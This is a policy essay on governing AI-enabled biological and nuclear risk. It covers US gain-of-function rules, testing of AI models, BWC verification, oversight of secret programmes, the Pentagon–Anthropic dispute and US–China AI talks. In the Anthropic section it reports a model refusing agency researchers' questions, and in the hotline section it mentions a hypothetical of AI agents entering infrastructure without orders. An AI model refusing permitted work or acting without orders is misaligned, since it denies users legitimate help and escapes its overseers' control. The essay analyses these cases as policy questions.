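Screening covers materials, but scientists can do dangerous work with materials they obtained legally. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, therefore restricts the experiments themselves. It applies to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could have serious consequences for society and that makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment.

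| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | None |
| Research that could turn into it | Only after an independent review body has examined the plan |
| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by institutions or people of concern | None |
| Other risky research abroad | Only after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |

A scientist applying for funding must state in writing whether the project might fall into one of the first two groups. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the university helps weigh the risks and plan how to avoid them. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If a funded experiment unexpectedly produces something dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The penalties resemble those for breaking the screening rules.

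Most scientists will state that their work is harmless, and the review body may audit up to 25% of those statements each year. Suppose a dishonest laboratory makes one false statement a year for four years. At the maximum rate, the chance that auditors pick at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.25)^4 ≈ 68%.

If auditors have staff to check only 5%, it falls to 19%. Auditors may also check a false statement without recognising that it is false, so the rule's deterrent effect will depend heavily on the audit budget.

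The policy classifies research by risk instead of using lists of named pathogens, as earlier rules did. This suits AI, because a newly designed organism won't be on any list. But the policy is vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall suspects that the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general.

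The American Society for Microbiology similarly objects, in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that broad categories will stop work needed to detect and treat disease. It argues that the money would be better spent on safe laboratories and training. The policy exempts the development of essential vaccines and treatments, but researchers often don't know at the start whether a project will lead to one, and a cautious university may avoid the subject. Publishing examples of approved and rejected projects would help more than adding another definition.

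Most of these rules do not apply to privately funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but a company that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules.

#### Designs that stay on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The restrictions apply once somebody proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

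The exemption for computational work makes sense for ordinary research, because most of it is harmless, nobody can catch a disease from a file, and officials can inspect a laboratory more easily than every computer. But a project that sets out to produce dangerous designs should need approval before it starts, because a file is easier to copy than a test tube, and someone in another country could build what the designer never intended to make.

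### Testing AI models and limiting access

As well as screening DNA and policing laboratories, a state can regulate the AI itself. AI companies have aimed their precautions mainly at beginners, so a government should test whether a model helps experts with unfamiliar problems. Officials with security clearances could use test questions that are too sensitive for any company to hold. The tests would cause developers some delay, and taxpayers would have to pay the salaries of scarce specialists.

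The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold fits language models better than biological design tools. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each unit of training data, Evo 2, the genome model with about 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion units of data, took

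6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24.

That is less than a quarter of the European threshold. A 2023 American executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have included Evo 2, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lower threshold for biology was sensible, although a small model trained on unusually informative data could still fall below it. Testing what a tool can do is more reliable than measuring its size, if a good test exists.

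The European law also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Tools in defence laboratories, which a rival would worry about most, therefore need separate rules.

After testing a model, a state can let anyone download it, allow its use only through a service that keeps records, or restrict its most sensitive functions to approved users. Downloads can't be undone, so testing has to come before release. A service lets the operator correct mistakes and notice odd patterns of use, but it needs staff. University groups build many biological design tools but don't have those staff, so a government that funds a tool should include money for testing and hosting in the grant.

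Anthropic's five cases show a weakness in approving users by identity, since a qualified scientist at a real institute may be the person a state is worried about. Approval should therefore cover a particular project for a limited time, and the operator should review the approval if the work changes. Legitimate researchers would find this tiresome, and those at small or foreign institutions would probably wait longest for approval.

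AI companies, DNA suppliers and contract laboratories may each see only a harmless-looking part of a project. Monrad and colleagues want a way to combine warning signs from all of them and pass them to the police. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on suppliers of laboratory services and materials. Combining the signs would also give the authorities a detailed view of lawful research, so the system would need strict rules about who may see the records and how long they are kept.

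### Limits on training data

A design tool learns from experimental data, so a state could restrict the data that would teach it the most about making pathogens more dangerous. Evo 2's developers voluntarily took a similar step when they left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Withholding data works best when few people hold it. Much of the older biological data is already public, and a government can't recall it.

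The scope therefore has to be limited to new results that link specific changes in a pathogen to greater danger. Researchers could publish their conclusions and let approved colleagues use the underlying data on a secure computer.

Rules meant to protect human genetic data, rather than to prevent weapons, show what happens when controls are broader. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a neuroscientist who went to download data from a study of children's development and found that a federal standard for highly sensitive information now applied. The rules slowed research and led scientists to look for workarounds, which is a bad result for any security measure.

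Two sets of pending American measures deal with biological data, but neither settles this problem. Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes bills that would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect genetic data systems from malicious actors. The bills would make theft harder but don't address what data a developer may use for training.

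The Treasury's proposal of October 2026 would restrict some American investment in foreign biotechnology. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, the technologies off limits in some transactions would include vaccines, as well as certain computational biology tools and automated laboratories. Keeping American money out of a rival's weapons research is reasonable, but a definition this broad would treat much of a country's medicine as a threat.

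### Defences worth funding

Controls slow an attacker down, and some will fail. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's three priorities for AI spending are surveillance, medical countermeasures and attribution. All three are good candidates for funding, though AI would improve some parts much more than others.

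**Surveillance.** Software can search hospital records, laboratory results and genetic sequences from sewage for signs of an unusual outbreak. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak six days sooner means responding when there are a quarter as many cases. But software can only search data that someone has collected, so it may be better to fund local clinics and sewage sampling before more advanced models.

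**Diagnostics.** American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The company Radical Numerics says its model can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, which would suit a border post. Before buying it, a government should pay for an independent test that includes many ordinary samples, to measure how often the model raises false alarms.

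**Vaccines and treatments.** OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of ingredients per gram of protein fell about 40%, from $698 to $422, and that people were still needed to keep the laboratory running. Savings like this could help with vaccines and diagnostic tests but don't shorten clinical trials, so a state also has to pay for standby factories and for trial plans agreed in advance.

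**Attribution.** The Commission still doubts that the United States is fully ready to identify who is behind the next biological attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Funding software would achieve little without reference samples from many laboratories and staff who practise using them. Suppliers' eight years of order records could give investigators another lead when a genetic match is uncertain.

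Protective equipment gains the least from AI but may be the best value, because it works against any germ and shouldn't alarm a rival. Governments tend to neglect it between emergencies. The United States drew down its stock of respirators in the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not properly replaced them when COVID-19 arrived.

The harm from being unprepared is easier to show than the benefit of preparation. After the 2001 anthrax letters, 32,000 people had to take preventive antibiotics, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

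Recent American decisions have reduced some of these capacities. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, including about 2,400 jobs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which tracks outbreaks. In August 2025 it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can quickly adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus, so these vaccines are well placed to benefit from faster design by AI. Paying for AI to find vaccine candidates is unlikely to produce many vaccines if the government also cuts the programmes that would develop them.

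### Talks on verifying the ban

All of these measures depend on a state policing itself. Other governments also want evidence that it isn't making weapons, but the BWC has no inspectors to provide it. After the United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001, members largely avoided the subject for two decades.

They returned to it in December 2022. EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, a US government statement, reports that members set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. Its subjects include compliance and verification, advances in science, transparency and national laws. The group was meant to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and otherwise before the next review conference, due by 2027.

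The group works by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed to create two modest bodies, one to advise on new science and one to coordinate assistance, but failed to reach consensus. The 2025 target passed without an agreement on verification, and at the end of 2026 the treaty still has no inspectorate.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what data it would use, who would run it or what would happen after it found something. The offer was still notable because the United States had rejected inspections in 2001. But other states would be unlikely to trust a system that Washington alone controlled, so the offer is hard to reconcile with the American objection,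 that same autumn, to anything resembling centralised global control of AI.

#### The case for AI verification

Much of the relevant information is already available outside the laboratory. Software could compare a state's annual declarations with scientific papers, patents and job advertisements in many languages, and with equipment purchases and satellite images. The comparison might show that a declared vaccine institute had stopped publishing, or that a factory was buying equipment that didn't fit its products. People could do this too, but not for thousands of sites every year.

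This approach might also ease the American objection of 2001 that inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets. Checking public records requires no access to a building, so inspectors would have to visit only the places where the records were inconsistent.

#### The case against it

Software can find an unusual laboratory, but whether the treaty bans its work depends on the purpose of that work. Purchase records can't show whether a laboratory stopped publishing because it is building a weapon, is protecting a patent or has lost its best scientist.

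Developers also have very few confirmed weapons programmes to learn from. If a model identified all five known programmes in its test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would identify all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Those old programmes might also look nothing like one that relies on AI.

A state that knew what the system looked for could arrange its records to avoid detection. States that publish a lot would attract more attention than secretive ones, so the system might put open states at a disadvantage.

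#### A worked example

Suppose five of 5,000 relevant laboratories are doing illicit weapons work. The software detects 95% of illicit laboratories and wrongly flags 2% of lawful ones. Both rates are hypothetical and optimistic.

| | Illicit | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratories | 5 | 4,995 |
| Flagged by the software | 4.75 | 99.9 |
| Still suspected after an independent second check with the same error rates | 4.5 | 2.0 |

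The software would flag about 105 laboratories, about five of them correctly, so a government that treated each flag as an accusation would be wrong about 95% of the time. Some states would use the mistaken flags to accuse their rivals, and a guilty state could point to the 100 innocent laboratories and claim that it had been flagged by mistake too.

The same result is much more useful for choosing where to look, because investigators would have 105 laboratories to examine instead of 5,000. If a second check made independent errors, about 69% of the suspicions it confirmed would be correct. That check would probably have to be a visit, since another program reading the same records might repeat the first one's mistakes. At two weeks per laboratory, one team would need about four years to visit all 105, and ten teams would need about five months.

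AI therefore doesn't remove the need for inspectors, and it gives states a reason to appoint some. To make the system acceptable, all members could receive the same raw data and run their own software on it, as they do with the earthquake sensors used to detect nuclear tests. Flags should remain confidential until the flagged laboratory has had a chance to explain. An agreement on shared data and voluntary visits seems more achievable by 2027 than an automatic judge of compliance, though even that agreement would need consensus.

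### Showing that biodefence is defensive

Defensive research can look like weapons research to outsiders, so a state has good reason to reassure them about its own work without waiting for an agreement.

BWC members have exchanged annual declarations since 1987 on subjects such as biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories. Many states don't submit them, and nobody checks the ones that arrive. The declarations would be more useful if they also covered AI. A government could state how many of its defence projects use biological design tools, for what general purpose and under whose supervision, without revealing any designs. Rivals could at least compare this information with what they had learned by other means.

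Outside review makes a declaration more believable. In 2016 Germany invited foreign experts to its military's microbiology institute in Munich to see how it demonstrated its compliance with the treaty. Such visits can't prove that nothing is hidden elsewhere, and the host chooses what to show. But repeated visits, with the visitors choosing some of the sites, would make a false declaration harder to maintain. For work that foreigners can't see, a state could use a domestic panel of scientists who have security clearances and don't depend on the defence ministry for money.

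The most convincing reassurance is to do less of the work that frightens people. A defence ministry could accept these limits:

- no building or testing of devices for spreading an agent;
- no creation of a more dangerous agent to study it, unless reviewers agree that no safer method would answer the question;
- no AI project aimed at producing dangerous designs without the same review, and no keeping of the designs after the defensive work is finished.

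The American policy of July 2026 partly achieves this. It covers government laboratories as well as universities, including in its ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The review body must publish annual reports on its recommendations, but it can leave out anything that might compromise national security. Agencies can also request a 30-day review for potentially dangerous work that is critical to national security. Secret biodefence projects, the research that most worries foreign governments, are likely to use both provisions, so those governments will learn least about them.

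The exemption for computational work also matters more in a defence laboratory than in a university. The laboratory could generate a large set of dangerous designs to test its detectors without entering the policy's review process. If it had to record each request to the model, the reason for it and the deletion of the results, cleared reviewers could later check that the designs had been used for detectors and vaccines. A rival state would still have to trust the reviewers, and might reasonably question whether the log was complete.

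## Checking secret programmes and securing restraint from rivals

A defence laboratory's log of its requests to an AI model and test results on missile-warning software are safeguards only if someone outside the organisation that produced them reads them and can act on what they contain. Few people can do this review, because the work is classified and private companies build much of the software. A reviewer may need a security clearance, specialist knowledge and help from a supplier's engineers.

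### Who can look, and who can stop a project

American institutions show what different reviewers can and can't do.

| Check | Access to secret work | Technical expertise | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Wide, but the department's head can close some subjects | Mostly in audit and investigation | None |
| Legislative committee | Depends on what the department discloses | A few staff | Strong, because it controls the money |
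| Cleared outside evaluators | Whatever the client shows them | High | None, unless a law provides it |
| Independent safety board | Wide within its legal remit | High | The American board can only recommend |
| Staff who report concerns | Direct | High on their own project | None, but they can alert the others |

An inspector general investigates a department from the inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The defence secretary can legally halt an audit that touches operational plans or intelligence, but must then give Congress his reasons. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

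Committees can refuse to pay for a project only if they know about it. For the most secret programmes, the Pentagon may brief only the senior members of each party on the defence committees. These few busy politicians are unlikely to ask whether a warning model's test cases resemble its training data. Congress had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding them in 1995.

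Outside evaluators can supply that expertise, but if the agency they review also hires them, it can end their contract. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, a group of scientists who had advised it on secret work for decades. Another agency kept the group going, but evaluators can't count on finding a new sponsor. A legislature can hire them instead, as in 1990, when three physicists with clearances reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons for a House committee and published an unclassified report.

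The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board monitors the plants and laboratories where the Energy Department makes and maintains warheads. It has its own engineers and publishes many of its findings. The energy secretary must answer its recommendations publicly but may reject them, and the board has no authority over the military's command systems. A national programme could create a similar board, with the power to block projects, for nuclear command software and secret biodefence. Commanders would object that outsiders could leave them without a tool they needed in a war. One answer is to let the head of government overrule the board, but only in writing and with a copy to the legislative committees within a week, so that someone is accountable for the project.

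Staff often know about a problem before any reviewer does. Western agencies learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, and protected reporting is meant to give people like him an easier option than defecting. This protection is weakest where staff need a security clearance, because an employee who loses it usually loses the job, and the American board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review whether the agency was right to withdraw it. Engineers at private suppliers need protection too, since they may be the only people who understand a model's faults.

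Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an agency runs a forbidden project, and four bodies each have a 30% chance of noticing it. If they look independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^4 ≈ 76%.

If all four rely on the agency's own list of projects and the agency has left this one off, the chance is zero. This is a realistic worry, because the secret American biodefence projects revealed in 2001 included some that nobody had reported to the National Security Council. Staff reports are valuable partly because they don't depend on the list.

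### Suppliers' terms as a check

An AI company can also limit what a government does with its models by writing restrictions into the contract. The company knows the model better than any inspector, and it can refuse to sell. But it usually can't see what happens on a classified network after the sale, and the government can turn to a supplier with fewer restrictions or download an open-weight model.

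The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has tested how effective such terms are. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The label bars the Pentagon from using Claude and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

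Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. It won in California in August. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found that the designation was invalid under one law and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

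The Pentagon's main argument was about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the majority:

- Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency;
- Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use;
- officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

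The majority decided that the law required only a reasonable judgement of risk. The dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent by the company.

Anthropic replied that it was not a supply chain risk, that Hegseth had less drastic options, and that he had violated its rights to free speech and due process. Some of the government's evidence was thin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

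The case is still open. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had asked the court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found the reasons later, and that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question.

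Neither of Anthropic's two limits mentions nuclear weapons, though an automated launch system would presumably count as a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's worry about refusals is strongest in nuclear command, where forces must always be able to carry out a valid order. That is a good reason to keep any model that its supplier can change out of the systems that carry launch orders, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier for proposing limits. If the ruling stands, a company that wants to forbid nuclear targeting will risk losing both the contract and its sales to every defence contractor, and most would probably give way.

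Relying on suppliers also raises a fair objection of principle, because companies, unlike elected governments, don't answer to voters for military operations. This is one more reason to put the most important limits in law and treat suppliers' terms as a backstop.

#### The White House accord

Four days after the ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI.) The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

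These commitments concern how companies run themselves and don't cover how armed forces use what they buy. An auditor might find a dangerous fault in a model before the Pentagon received it, but would need the Pentagon's permission to examine the model on a classified network. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it adds little to the checks on secret work.

### The objection that restraint helps rivals

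Even a state with excellent oversight may hesitate to bind itself while its rivals remain unrestrained. Trump expressed this fear in November 2026, in remarks quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*: "whoever wins SI wins". The fear has some basis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to decide and act faster than their enemies.

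Measures of restraint differ in their effects on security, which the objection overlooks. Let *u* be the change in a state's security if it adopts a measure alone, and *m* the change if its rival adopts it too. If *u* is positive, the state should adopt the measure without waiting for its rival. If *u* is negative but *m* is positive, it should bargain with its rival. If both are negative, the rival is right to expect the state to refuse.

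| Measure | If one state adopts it alone | What the rival's agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent warning channel and tests | Fewer false alarms at home | Fewer on the other side |
| DNA screening | Fewer dangerous orders from domestic suppliers | Buyers can't simply order from the rival's suppliers |
| No automated launch | No launch by a faulty machine, but weaker deterrence if the leaders are vulnerable | No chance of two machines setting each other off |
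| Limits on tracking submarines | Loss of a military advantage | Both keep their second-strike forces |
| No intrusion into nuclear command networks | Loss of intelligence and of a wartime option | Fewer scares in a crisis |

A state gains from making its nuclear warning systems safer even if its rival does nothing. Suppose each of two rivals has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of launching by mistake. If one cuts its own chance to 1 in 10,000, the combined risk falls from about 0.2% to 0.11% a year. A mistaken launch by either side would be a disaster for both, so the safer state also gains if its rival copies the safeguard, and it may even want to publish the general method.

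Screening DNA orders also benefits a state whose rivals don't do it, at least against small groups, which have to buy DNA from someone. Loosening the rules at home would not help a state catch up with a rival's state laboratory, which can make its own DNA. A state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea would give up little security by banning automated launch, but a state whose leaders and missiles an enemy might destroy together would give up more.

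The objection is strongest for submarine tracking. Software that finds missile submarines also finds the attack submarines that sink ships in a conventional war, so a navy that gave it up would be weaker in both nuclear and conventional war. The same limit would also affect countries differently, because the United States hides its missile submarines in the open ocean while Russia and China keep theirs close to home. The United States would be giving up an ability it can use in return for limits on one its rivals can hardly use. It would probably want something else in exchange, such as fewer Chinese missile silos.

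Inspectors could not check a promise about software, because a navy could copy the software in minutes. A promise to keep submarine-hunting ships and drones out of agreed waters would be easier to check, since the defender patrols those waters anyway. An admiral would still worry about attack submarines sheltering there among the missile submarines.

### Agreements that need no inspectors

States have made useful nuclear agreements without the right to inspect each other's facilities. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The lists cover reactors and fuel plants but not command centres,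 so the agreement did not protect the command centres near Nur Khan air base in 2025.

States could make a similar declaration about AI, each naming the nuclear tasks it keeps free of AI, such as choosing targets during an attack. Rivals could not confirm that a state was complying, but its own lawyers and inspectors could enforce a specific promise, and a defector or a leak could expose a lie.

Hotlines need agreed definitions to be of much use. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders. He thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A call might help, but officials would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and who answers. The investor Stephen Wu asks in the same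 article whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

A mutual ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be more ambitious. Since a victim can't easily tell spying from sabotage, the clearest rule would forbid entering the networks for any purpose.

Nobody could verify that no intruder was present, though time would work against a cheat, who would have to stay hidden until a war. If the owner has a 20% chance of finding the intruder each year, the chance over five years is

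1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 67%.

The 20% figure is invented, and a skilled attacker might do better. A third party could also plant evidence of a breach. Some networks carry both conventional and nuclear orders, and an enemy could use a list of protected networks to learn where to look. The two sides could reduce the problem by naming functions instead of networks, starting with early-warning satellites and the links that carry launch orders. Each would lose some intelligence about the other's readiness, which is the main reason to doubt that either would sign.

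### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing began talking about AI again in 2026. Their first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue gets under way") reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two teams.

Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely, except that the American one calls the subject "SI" and the Chinese one "AI". Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", without mentioning nuclear or biological weapons.

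Bessent described part of the agenda on 10 November. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that he wanted to discuss testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and setting up the incident channel, but did not say whether the channel was working yet. Biological risks could come up in the discussion of model testing, since companies already test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Nuclear command fits less easily into talks led by a finance minister and a trade negotiator.

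Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This agreement sounds much broader than the sentence on nuclear use that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of ensuring "that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death") notes that the Chinese foreign ministry listed no limits on military systems.

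The Czech article also asks whether approving a whole operation counts as human involvement, or whether a commander has to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose the targets for days. The 2024 sentence at least specified the decision it covered. Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

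In Shenzhen, nuclear weapons came up mainly in a separate meeting with Vladimir Putin. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

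The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Expectations were modest, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The United States has tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips while the talks go on.

Talking still does much less harm than the objection about helping rivals suggests. Former American officials argue in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the US government learns about China's advances and weaknesses from such talks, although China presumably learns something in return. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency forces them to.

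A rule about NC3 may have better prospects in a military channel. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two defence ministries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Its published agenda was about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation in general. An agreement on what to do when one side finds an intruder in its warning network would fit that purpose, and defence officials could negotiate it without waiting for the trade talks.
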